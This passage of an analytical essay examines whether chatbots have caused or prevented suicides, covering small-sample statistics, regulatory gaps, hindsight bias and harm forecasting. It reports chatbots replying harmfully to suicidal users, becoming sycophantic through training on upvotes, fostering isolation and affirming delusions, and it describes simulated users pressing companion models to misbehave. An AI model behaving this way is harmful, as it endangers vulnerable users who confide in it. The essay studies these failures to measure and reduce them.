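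In half of the test, the user gave all five signs in one message, and in the other half, the user spread them over 21 turns. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. Four of them (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) met the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of cases when the signs came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it in 68% to 97% and 59% to 87% of cases.

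GPT-5.5 was therefore among the safer systems when a user openly described a suicidal crisis, but it almost always fell short of the test's standard when a user mentioned trouble gradually. The two tests used different standards, but they suggest that its safeguards depend heavily on users saying explicitly what is wrong. Someone who begins by asking for homework help and slowly starts to confide, as Adam Raine allegedly did, may not say it explicitly for months.

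A missed hint is much less serious than a harmful reply. Many friends would also answer a question about pasta without noticing that the person had mentioned sleeping badly ten minutes earlier. Experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions while a simulated user pressed them to misbehave. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn ones. This increase doesn't show that the models' replies got worse as the conversation went on, because an independent 9.8% risk in every reply would have made about 51% of the longer conversations unsafe. Only some of the scenarios concerned self-harm,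 and the simulated users were deliberately difficult.

The choice of model made a large difference in the same experiment. After seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna had behaved unsafely in about 5% of conversations, compared with about 50% for the much older GPT-4o mini.

OpenAI's own tests also show improvement. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. It estimated that replies breaking those rules had become 65% less common in real use. OpenAI wrote the rules and graded the answers, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test. But if the results are even roughly right, current models may be safer than those from 2024, and studies of either group may misjudge the risks of the other.

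### Two readings of the same evidence

Chatbots may help the average user a little and also contribute to a small number of deaths. The Therabot trial and the loneliness experiments support the claim of a benefit, though mainly for support chatbots and over short periods. The chat logs and the simulated crises support the claim about deaths, because they show chatbots giving replies that could plausibly make a suicidal person worse.

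The other reading is that chatbots have had no net effect on deaths. With over a billion users, some people will die after long and upsetting conversations with a chatbot, just as some die after arguments with their families. Relatives and journalists will find a few of those conversations, and the cases will look like a wave of deaths caused by chatbots even if the total number of deaths has not changed. This is quite possible, given how many deaths would be expected among so many users anyway and that some people say a chatbot kept them alive.

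There is no good way yet to choose between these readings, and we don't know whether chatbots have contributed to more deaths than they have prevented. They have very likely done both at least once, given what the worst logs show and the millions of conversations chatbots have had with suicidal people.

A net effect of zero on deaths could mean that chatbots leave everyone's risk unchanged, or that they cause 500 deaths a year and prevent another 500. A government deciding whether to ban chatbots would care mostly about the net effect. A company deciding how its chatbot should answer a suicidal user would still have good reason to work on the deaths chatbots cause, since it could reduce them without giving up the benefit.

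### What data would decide between them?

Chatbots could cause thousands of suicides a year through an effect far too small for any ordinary trial to detect. Suppose researchers gave a chatbot to half of a group of volunteers for a year and kept it from the other half, and the chatbot raised the suicide rate by 10%. If the volunteers' baseline suicide rate matched the global rate, the trial would need about 37 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Among 850 million users, the same increase would mean over 7,500 additional deaths a year.

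The same trial would need far fewer people if it counted suicide attempts as well as deaths. WHO reports indications that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may have attempted it. With an outcome 20 times as common, the trial would need about 1.9 million people. No university could run a trial that large alone, but 1.9 million people is less than 1% of ChatGPT's users.

A company could test a chatbot's replies without taking the chatbot away from anyone, by randomly assigning users to two versions that both seem safe and comparing what happens to them. For example, one version could end a conversation about suicide after giving a helpline number, and the other could keep talking. Clinicians already disagree about which of these is better, so the company would not knowingly give either group the worse treatment. The test would show which replies save lives, but not whether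 chatbots in general cause deaths.

Researchers could also run a case-control study comparing the chat histories of users who died by suicide with those of living users of the same age and sex who had shown similar signs of distress. If the chatbot had discouraged the first group from seeking help much more often, it would be much less plausible that it was merely present and did not contribute to the deaths. If its replies to both groups were similar, the chat logs cited in lawsuits would be weaker evidence that it contributed than they seem.

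Researchers could also check whether calls to crisis lines or visits to emergency departments change soon after a chatbot service goes down for a day or a company replaces its model overnight. In these cases, millions of people lose or gain a certain kind of reply at once, for reasons unrelated to their mental health.

Most of these studies need two sets of records that no single organization currently holds. OpenAI can see what its users wrote but usually doesn't learn whether they are still alive. Hospitals and death registries record who attempted suicide or died, but not what those people had said to a chatbot. Linking the two would involve some of people's most private conversations, so an independent body would probably have to do it, under strict rules and with names removed.

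## Which reasoning errors led to the underestimate?

Nobody knows whether chatbots have caused more deaths than they have prevented, so it would be unfair to blame people in 2019 or 2021 for getting the net effect wrong. But they were more confident than their evidence allowed. Psychiatric reviewers called the risk "extremely low" after looking at a few hundred people, and regulators assumed they could judge a product's dangers by its stated purpose. Some of these errors were easy to spot at the time, while others look obvious only now that we know about the deaths.

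### What one adverse event in 759 can show

The psychiatric reviewers reported one adverse event among 759 participants, a rate of 0.13%. Chance strongly affects a rate based on a single event, since one more event would have doubled it and one fewer would have made it zero. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count, runs from about 0.003% to 0.73%, a more than 200-fold difference.

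The interval also depends on which people go into the calculation:

| People in the calculation | Adverse events | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the studies recruited | 1 in 759 | 0.13% | 0.003% to 0.73% |
| The sample sizes in the review's own table | 1 in 688 | 0.15% | 0.004% to 0.81% |
| The schizophrenia study where the event happened | 1 in 13 | 7.7% | 0.2% to 36% |

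The difference between 759 and 688 hardly matters, but the true rate for people with schizophrenia could have been anywhere from negligible to more than a third.

The review mentions no deaths, which is less reassuring than it sounds. Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations in which nobody died. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that a complication they had never seen could still happen to the next patient. It recommended the "rule of three", which the statistician James Hanley had described in 1983. If none of n people has had an event, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n.

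The rule comes from a short calculation. If each person independently has a risk p, the chance that all n of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the risk at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is more than about 30

The absence of deaths among 759 people excludes only a risk higher than about 1 in 250 (3/759). A product that killed one user in 1,000 within weeks would be a scandal, but there was a 47% chance that studies of this size would record no deaths from it.

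Suicide is much rarer still. The US rate was 13.9 per 100,000 people in 2019, when the review came out, according to the CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, and it has stayed near 14 since then. The studies in the review lasted three weeks on average. To expect one suicide in that time at the ordinary rate, researchers would have needed this many people:

1 ÷ (14/100,000 × 3/52) ≈ 124,000

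Among 759 people, the expected number of suicides was 0.006. Even if the chatbots had made suicide 100 times as likely, there was a better than even chance that nobody would have died. The ten studies therefore contain almost no information about suicide.

Treating 1 in 250 as an estimate of the risk would be just as wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper limits to be cautious can make worse decisions, and recommends combining the data with everything else they know. In 2019 a doctor knew that clinicians had approved every line of a chatbot like Woebot, and could reasonably guess that its risk of killing someone was far below 1 in 250. But this confidence came almost entirely from knowing how Woebot worked, rather than from the data on 759 participants, so it applied only to products that worked in a similar way.

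Applying the reviewers' rate to the 850 million people who used ChatGPT each week in December 2025 gives about 1.1 million adverse events. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of planning suicide in their conversations, but the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. A suicidal conversation may end with the user feeling better, so it isn't equivalent to an adverse event in a trial, such as the one case of paranoia. The estimate of adverse events is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 28,000 to 6.2 million.

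The clearest error was calling the risk "extremely low" without giving an upper limit, which the reviewers could have calculated with one division. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) had advised emergency doctors about a similar problem, noting that researchers often left out the confidence interval when they had seen no adverse events. The reviewers were careful about many other things, but stating the upper limit would have made this claim much harder to misread.

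### From scripted chatbots to generative ones

The psychiatric reviewers wrote about the risk of "chatbots", which they defined to include everything from Siri to animated counsellors. Their evidence came mostly from programs that followed scripts, as was normal for the field. In 2021, *A Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent for a Mental Health Care App* described mental health chatbots as often scripted, and in 2024, *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* reported that the vast majority still worked from rules or stored replies.

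A scripted chatbot's replies can be read in advance, unlike a generative chatbot's. A less obvious difference is that scripted chatbots tend to be repetitive and impersonal. The 2024 paper treats this as a weakness because it makes them less effective, and the 2021 paper notes that people often stopped using mental health apps after a few attempts. But boredom may also have protected users, since few people spend hours a night with a program that keeps repeating itself. When developers made chatbots more interesting, they kept people from leaving but also removed a limit on how attached people could become.

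The reviewers deserve little blame for this. When they searched for studies in 2018, no popular chatbot worked like ChatGPT. They also warned that research was not keeping up with the technology. Half of their ten studies had begun collecting data more than three years earlier, and one relied on a motion sensor that Microsoft had since discontinued.

Citing trials of scripted chatbots as evidence that a generative one was safe became harder to excuse after 2020, when Nabla published a test in which GPT-3 told a simulated patient to die. The Tessa case shows how easily people can make this error unintentionally, because a supplier can add a generative feature to a chatbot after its trials are over.

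### Judging a chatbot by its purpose

The FDA's 2019 guidance on wellness products depended heavily on what a company said its product was for. OpenAI's early rules for developers were similar: they were strict about apps built for friendship and much more relaxed about most others.

Regulators have good reasons to start with a product's purpose. People can hurt themselves with kitchen knives, but nobody would want shops to treat every knife as a weapon. Regulators also have to begin somewhere, and companies usually know what most of their customers want.

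People have always talked to computers about things the programs weren't built for. The psychiatric reviewers themselves mentioned that "Alexa, help me relax" was one of the most common requests to Amazon's assistant in the summer of 2017. That request is far less serious than telling a speaker you want to die, but it showed that users were turning to a general-purpose assistant for help with their moods, and a regulator could have asked Amazon what else they were saying.

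Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from December 2025 in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as the year before. About 72% of this group had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. A regulator who looked only at products sold for health would have missed most of this use.

It was reasonable in 2019 to sort products by their intended purpose, but a mistake not to check whether people used them that way. Predicting that some people would tell a homework assistant their secrets was much easier than predicting how many would.

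### One bad message or months of agreement

After Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 for posting racist abuse, many developers pictured harm as a single shocking message and built filters and tests for such messages. Dinan and colleagues found that most tools for spotting offensive language in chatbot conversations looked for keywords. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes new measures of "toxicity" and software to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

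A filter that blocks a racist insult prevents a real harm, and people agree much more easily on whether a single message is offensive than on whether a relationship is unhealthy.

Judging each reply separately can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. Suppose a teenager writes every night that nobody else understands him, and the chatbot answers, "I'm glad you can talk to me." An employee who checked that reply would approve it, and would probably approve it again the next night. After 200 nights the teenager may have stopped trying to talk to anyone else, yet the employee could read all 200 replies separately without finding one to remove.

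Even Dinan and colleagues, who warned about systems agreeing with users, thought partly in these terms. They gave a user feeling insulted as an example of short-term harm and negative stereotypes as an example of long-term harm. They discussed emotional dependence elsewhere, but the tests they released were mainly quick checks for particular faults, and they said such tests could not prove a system had no faults.

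OpenAI's staff also saw part of the problem in 2022, when they complained that existing tests tended to ignore how and where people used a model, and that measuring a model's effect on society was even harder than classifying its individual replies. Dinan and colleagues had described the yea-sayer effect a year earlier, so this error was visible before ChatGPT existed. Correcting it would have been hard, because researchers would have had to follow conversations for months, and users might have objected.

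### Holding the number of users fixed

The psychiatric reviewers expected talking to chatbots to become common, but they described the risk as if the number of users would not matter. OpenAI did consider the number of users, and said in its 2022 account that it liked to start with a small group and learn from them before releasing a product more widely.

Small pilots reveal common problems but almost always miss rare harms. If one user in 20 gets a rude reply, a pilot with a few hundred people will reveal it. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a pilot with 3,000 users has a 97% chance of finding nothing. With a billion users, the same chatbot would seriously harm 10,000 people.

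ChatGPT also grew too fast for anyone to learn much at each size. In *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 문 (2026) reported for a Korean news site that ChatGPT had a million users within five days, more than 100 million weekly users after a year, and a billion users in July 2026, after three years and eight months. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as then saying that it had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. If the rate of harm per user stayed the same, total harm rose by 20% without any change to the product.

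A falling harm rate may not be enough to offset this growth. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
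| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became nearly twice as safe per conversation, and the number of harmful conversations still rose by two thirds.

The totals are rough and probably too high because Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations and applied them to ordinary ones, including those with other companies' chatbots. The totals also count harmful responses, not injuries. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that exposure had risen while the harm rate had fallen. But the arithmetic shows how a company can truthfully report that its chatbot is getting safer while more people receive harmful responses.

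Even without an accurate forecast of user numbers, the reviewers could have worked out the total harm for a million users and for 100 million, and seen that "extremely low" meant something very different in each case. The researchers who tested Siri in 2018 had already made this point about rare medical errors. Nobody in 2019 could have known that ChatGPT would have a billion users, and OpenAI itself overestimated the growth, since it had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025.

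### Losing the vulnerable few in the average

Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues pooled four trials in 2020 and found that chatbot users became less depressed on average. The average is the right measure for a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to everyone, but it can improve while some people get much worse. If 90 of 100 users improve by three points on a depression questionnaire and the other ten worsen by seven, the average improvement is two points. A report that gives only that average makes the chatbot look mildly helpful for everyone.

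Averages are especially misleading for suicide because the risk varies so much between groups. In 2023 the overall US rate was 14.1 per 100,000, but among people aged 75 and over it was 40.7 for men and 5.1 for women (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*). A company that used the national rate for a companion chatbot popular with elderly widowers would underestimate the expected number of suicides among them by about two-thirds.

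Researchers often excluded people at high risk from their trials, and the mistake was to apply the results to those people anyway. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* shows how this could happen after a product's release. Its reviewers found six of the treatments they had studied available to the public. All six relied on stating who should and shouldn't use them, and the reviewers found no evidence that anyone was still checking their safety.

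This error was avoidable. Henderson and colleagues had written in 2017 that vulnerable people might rely on chatbots such as Woebot, and makers of companion chatbots knew that loneliness drew many people to their products.

### Taking missing reports for missing harm

If nobody records adverse events, a dangerous treatment and a safe one look the same. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported on adverse events. Trials that included people with schizophrenia were more likely to do so, presumably because their researchers were more worried.

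The single event in the 2019 review happened in a study of people with schizophrenia, so it may have been recorded partly because staff were watching closely. Other studies in the review might have found problems if they had monitored participants as closely.

In the 13 groups of app users for which the 2024 reviewers could calculate a rate, 6.7% of people got worse. At that rate, about 50 of the 759 participants would have got worse. The comparison is loose, because nearly half of the 759 took part for only a day, and some people get worse whatever treatment they receive. But a count of one is low enough to suggest that most studies weren't counting such cases.

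The number of adverse events a study reports also depends heavily on how it defines them. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* cites research in which patients in face-to-face therapy had about 12 adverse events each. Therapists are surely not thousands of times more dangerous than chatbots, so those researchers were probably counting every bad experience they could find.

The same error can occur after a product's release. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, for cases in which a chatbot had responded harmfully to an American user who was thinking about suicide or self-harm. They found two for 2024, both of them suicides, but estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations that year. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the database contained fewer than one in a thousand of these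 conversations. Journalists can report a death that a family talks about, but they will almost never hear about a bad conversation that the user survived and kept private.

Gaffney and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that few studies checked for harm, so anyone who read their review could tell that the lack of reported harm was weak evidence of safety.

### A legal category with no duty to report

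The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems largely by function, which put most chatbots in the limited-risk tier. A law for the whole economy has to sort products somehow, and companies and regulators can at least identify a product's function before it goes on sale. Sorting by actual harm instead would mean waiting until products had hurt people.

Regulators who classify products before they have the evidence need a way to discover mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the final AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models. A small company with a companion chatbot in the limited-risk tier has no such duty. If its users are harmed, the authorities may never learn of it, and the lack of reports will seem to confirm that the product belonged in that tier.

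American states have a similar gap. California's law on the most advanced AI models and a New York law that starts in 2027 require a few large developers to report only catastrophic incidents, security breaches and cases where a company loses control of its AI. One user's death would not normally qualify. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as of May 2026.

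Putting companion chatbots in a lightly regulated category was defensible in 2021 because there were no known deaths. Omitting any duty that would have shown whether the category was right was much harder to justify.

### Did incentives matter more than reasoning?

Perhaps the companies didn't misjudge the risk. A company that earns money from attention has reason to build a chatbot that people find hard to stop using, and to avoid looking too closely at what happens to its users. It may also fear that a competitor will release a similar product first.

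In its 2018 charter, OpenAI was concerned that developing very advanced AI could become a competitive race without enough time for safety. In 2022 it acknowledged that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit", and said it would invest in safety research even when that conflicted with commercial value. OpenAI's staff therefore knew that safety and commercial interests could conflict, but these statements aren't evidence that the conflict changed any decision about emotionally vulnerable users.

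The evidence about other companies is more specific, though much of it is disputed. Replika trained its model on upvotes, which made it too agreeable. Character.AI's founders allegedly left Google because it would not release their chatbot. But a company can train on upvotes because it sincerely thinks that happy users are well served, and the founders may have believed that Google was too cautious. Internal emails would be much better evidence than either of these.

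Commercial incentives don't explain the other early judgments well. The psychiatric reviewers declared no conflicts of interest, and the FDA and the European Commission earned nothing from the time people spent on Replika. The reviewers and regulators still underestimated the risk or left it largely unexamined.

Companies' reliance on commercial figures may explain why the errors lasted. A company notices within days when users leave, because its revenue falls, but its figures look excellent if users stay and slowly become more isolated. It would have to pay for a separate study to learn that something was wrong, and the study might produce evidence for a lawsuit against it.

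OpenAI's 2022 account also understated the conflict between safety and usefulness. Developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3. The preferred models were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, so OpenAI took this as a case where safety and usefulness went together. It listed exceptions, such as automated copywriting, which helps the user but harms other people by filling the internet with junk.

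The account doesn't discuss users who prefer replies that are bad for them. Sycophancy works this way, so a company that treats users' ratings as evidence of safety will train its model to be more sycophantic. It is especially hard to tell whether such a company is sincerely mistaken or commercially motivated, because the product is the same either way.

### Unheeded warnings and the attention to disinformation

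Companies may also have understood the warnings but not acted on them. Three of the people who warned in 2021 about agreeable chatbots worked at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, later offered the flirtatious chatbot "Big sis Billie". OpenAI restricted companion chatbots in its early rules and then released its own open-ended chatbot.

This explanation fits companies better than it fits regulators or doctors. But a warning in a research paper may never reach the people who design a product. Those who did read it would have found no probability or date in it, and they were reading many other warnings at the same time.

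Most public warnings about language models concerned risks other than conversation, such as disinformation. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, as The Decoder recalled after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had at first designed its rules and its systems for detecting misuse around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long pieces of propaganda, but later found in a pilot that such limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules.

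By then OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were far more common than it had expected. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies.

Even the surprises involved people misusing the model. None of the examples is about an ordinary user who comes to harm in an ordinary conversation. In June 2022, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* mentioned bias and insecure code as examples of weaknesses that developers should document. In January 2023, Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* listed email scammers, bots, stalkers and hackers among the early worries about ChatGPT. In all of these examples, someone uses a chatbot against other people or relies on it for work that turns out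 to be faulty.

Those worries were reasonable, and disinformation was worth studying. But a safety team that looks mainly for attackers will tend to overlook a teenager who breaks no rules and comes back every night. This seems to explain much of what OpenAI missed, but not all of it, because OpenAI's documentation from the GPT-3 period had mentioned replies that encourage self-harm, and self-harm was one of the categories its software looked for. OpenAI ended its 2022 account by asking what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. The first widely reported death linked to a chatbot came about a year later, on a different company's app.

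### Which errors could people have seen in 2021?

The danger that the early papers missed may look more obvious now because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments published in 1975. The reprint, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), reports that people who were told how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, even when what they were told was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description had been relevant.

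In two further experiments, people overestimated both what they would have known without being told the outcome and what others had known. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", according to PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005). The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists two failures and one success, whose first experiment had 890 participants.

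Fischhoff was partly inspired by a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls how people blamed a navy commander for missing signals that had been "buried in noise" before the attack. Early warnings about chatbots were similarly easy to miss. A safety team in 2021 could read about disinformation, prejudice, leaks of private data and a dozen other dangers, and a sentence about a suicidal user would not have stood out among them as it does now.

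One way to guard against hindsight is to count an error as visible only if someone had pointed it out by the end of 2021, or if simple arithmetic on published figures would have exposed it. The errors involving small samples and missing reports easily meet this test, because the statistical methods were decades old and reviewers had already complained about the lack of safety data. The focus on single messages also meets it. Researchers could have avoided all three errors without foreseeing ChatGPT.

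Judging chatbots by their purpose was less clearly an error. There was evidence that people confided in programs of every kind, but almost none that they would do so for hours a day with an assistant they had started using for schoolwork. In 2021, a prediction of Adam Raine's case would have sounded far-fetched, and expecting a regulator to have planned for it would be hindsight bias. Relying on the legal category was also less clearly an error. Its effect on companion chatbots was foreseeable, since Replika already had millions of users, but its effect on general-purpose assistants was much less so.

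Any list like this one is also biased, because we know about the deaths and so look for errors that made people too relaxed. If chatbots had turned out to be harmless, a historian could have found errors that made people too worried, such as Weizenbaum generalising from a few anecdotes. Fischhoff distinguished hindsight bias from what people can learn once they know an outcome, and we did learn something new from the deaths about how long and how intimately people would talk to these programs. But his experiments give us reason to distrust anyone who now remembers having known all along that chatbots could be dangerous. What people wrote in 2021 is better evidence of what they expected than what they say today.

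## How should harm from current chatbots and agents be forecast?

Forecasters can avoid most of the early errors by stating exactly which harm they are counting, estimating exposure separately from the harm rate, and giving ranges and dates. Mengesha and colleagues turned much of this into a procedure that takes an hour or two per question, and tried it on American conversations about suicide and self-harm. A similar approach can give a rough forecast for personal agents, which send messages and spend money for their users. On the assumptions below, mistakes by Meta's agent, Muse, would cost about 20,000 people in the US and Canada at least $100 each in 2027, but the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

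### Deciding what to count

The procedure starts with a "monitoring question", which has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. In the case study, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

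Forecasters have to define what they are counting, and their choices can change the answer several times over. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who are online use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that the Pew Research Center found that only 10% of Americans use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the number exposed could be about 11 million or about 70 million, depending on the definition.

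A question can also be too narrow. One that covers only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help excludes all adults, as well as teenagers who survived, and may leave too few cases to show a trend. Mengesha and colleagues suggest reconsidering the question when cases that meet only some of its criteria greatly outnumber those that meet all of them.

### Estimating exposure and harm separately

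The next step is to estimate exposure and total harm for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rank the possible methods in four tiers:

| Tier | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source, such as a register of drug side effects |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | Give no estimate, because the range is more than a hundredfold or the experts can't agree |

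The case study used the second method because no count of the conversations was available. Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly users and assumed that 18% were American. They then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The second number is about 70% of the US population, including children, so it probably includes many people twice because they use more than one chatbot.

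They multiplied the number of these users by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Adding up the monthly results gave 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests, using 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even as the rate per conversation fell.

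The annual totals don't show how much harm changed within 2025. The same assumptions give an average of about 46,000 harmful conversations a week in 2024, roughly 145,000 a week in July 2025 and 29,000 a week that December, below the 2024 average. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. Forecasts for 2027 should therefore use monthly or quarterly data where available.

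The December figure may be too low, though. It assumes that every company's chatbot improved in the same months as OpenAI's did.

### Four trajectories

Once the estimates are ready, the directions of the two trends determine the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

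If harm is classed as "concentrating", fewer people face the risk but each is worse off, so a government might protect that group rather than restrict the product for everyone. If harm is classed as "mitigating", existing safeguards may be working, though someone should keep monitoring them in case they fail.

Mengesha and colleagues classified the suicide case study as mitigating, but only 58.6% of their simulations gave that result. Each simulation drew random values from ranges that assumed the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. Another 9.8% of the simulations came out as "escalating" and 31.6% as "unclassifiable", meaning the trends were too uncertain or too flat to classify. The error factors were rough guesses, so the percentages are not precise to a decimal place.

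The label "mitigating" is also easy to misread. A minister who saw only the label might relax, even though total harm had risen by two thirds between the two years.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Some errors cancel out when a forecaster compares two years. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of users in crisis that OpenAI published in October 2025, 0.15%, and applied it to every month from January 2024. If the true share was 0.3% in both 2024 and 2025, the totals double but the trend stays the same. If people confided in chatbots more in 2025 than in 2024, the trend changes too.

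They also applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. This assumption became riskier as ChatGPT's share of users fell, by their estimate, from around 80% to around 60%. It seems especially doubtful for companion chatbots. When Liao and colleagues simulated suicidal crises on commercial products, companion chatbots averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose assistants.

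The case study doesn't separate users by age or health. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT, but many were teenagers. A forecaster should therefore repeat the procedure for teenagers on such platforms, using a harm rate measured there. People with a history of psychosis also need a separate estimate, because the danger for them is often that a chatbot agrees with a delusion without ever mentioning suicide.

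### How many people will use AI for companionship?

The best forecasts of future exposure come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts' forecasts of the share of American adults who will use AI for companionship at least once a day. A July 2025 poll put the share at 6%.

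| Year | Median expert forecast | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 15% to 45% |

The typical expert saw a 50% chance that the true figure would fall inside the range. Members of the public expected 20% in 2040.

With today's population, the range for 2030 means about 27 million to 68 million adults. If daily use seriously harmed one person in 100,000 each year, that would be 270 to 680 people a year. The harm rate is much more uncertain than the number of users, so better forecasts of use alone won't make the total precise.

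The 6% baseline is also hard to reconcile with Pew's later finding that 4% use chatbots for companionship at all. Differences in wording or sampling seem a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in use. To score the forecasts fairly, someone will need to ask the same question in the same way in 2027.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Forecasts of harm are harder to find than forecasts of use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and 35% among members of the public.

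This question would miss most of the harm that families have linked to chatbots. A thousand people could die separately, after different conversations, without any single event reaching 50 deaths. The forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

Even a forecast with a number and a date may be impossible to score. In May 2021, MaxR asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how many customers the largest romantic AI companion would have before 2025 (*What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, 2021). The community's forecast was 5.84 million. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in February 2025, so nobody learned how accurate the forecast was. Such problems are likely because companies count their users so inconsistently.

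A good forecasting question specifies the source that will settle it and what happens if that source publishes nothing. For example: "Will OpenAI's last published estimate before 31 December 2027 put the share of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning above 0.15%? If OpenAI publishes no new estimate before then, the question is void."

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

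score = (probability given − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 5% chance scores 0.90 if it happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. One result shows little, since unlikely things do happen, but after 50 questions it becomes clear who tends to be overconfident. If the psychiatric reviewers of 2019 had made forecasts like this, later researchers would have known how much weight to give the next forecasts.

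### Looking for rare harms

The rule of three also shows how many people a company must follow to find a rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000 a year, the company needs to follow about 300,000 users for a year. One case wouldn't show that the chatbot was responsible, but the company would know what to investigate.

Simulated conversations are cheaper, and a developer can run hundreds of thousands of them, but they need to be long enough. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao and colleagues found that only 16% of unsafe seven-turn conversations first became unsafe at the chatbot's first reply, while 44% did so after the third. A million one-turn tests would give a precise estimate of how often the first reply is unsafe, but would miss the failures that appear later.

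### Reporting harm as doctors report side effects

Drug regulators look beyond trials to find rare harms. Britain set up a reporting scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors report suspected side effects on a yellow card and don't have to prove that the drug was responsible. Analysts look for suspicious patterns across many reports and then investigate them.

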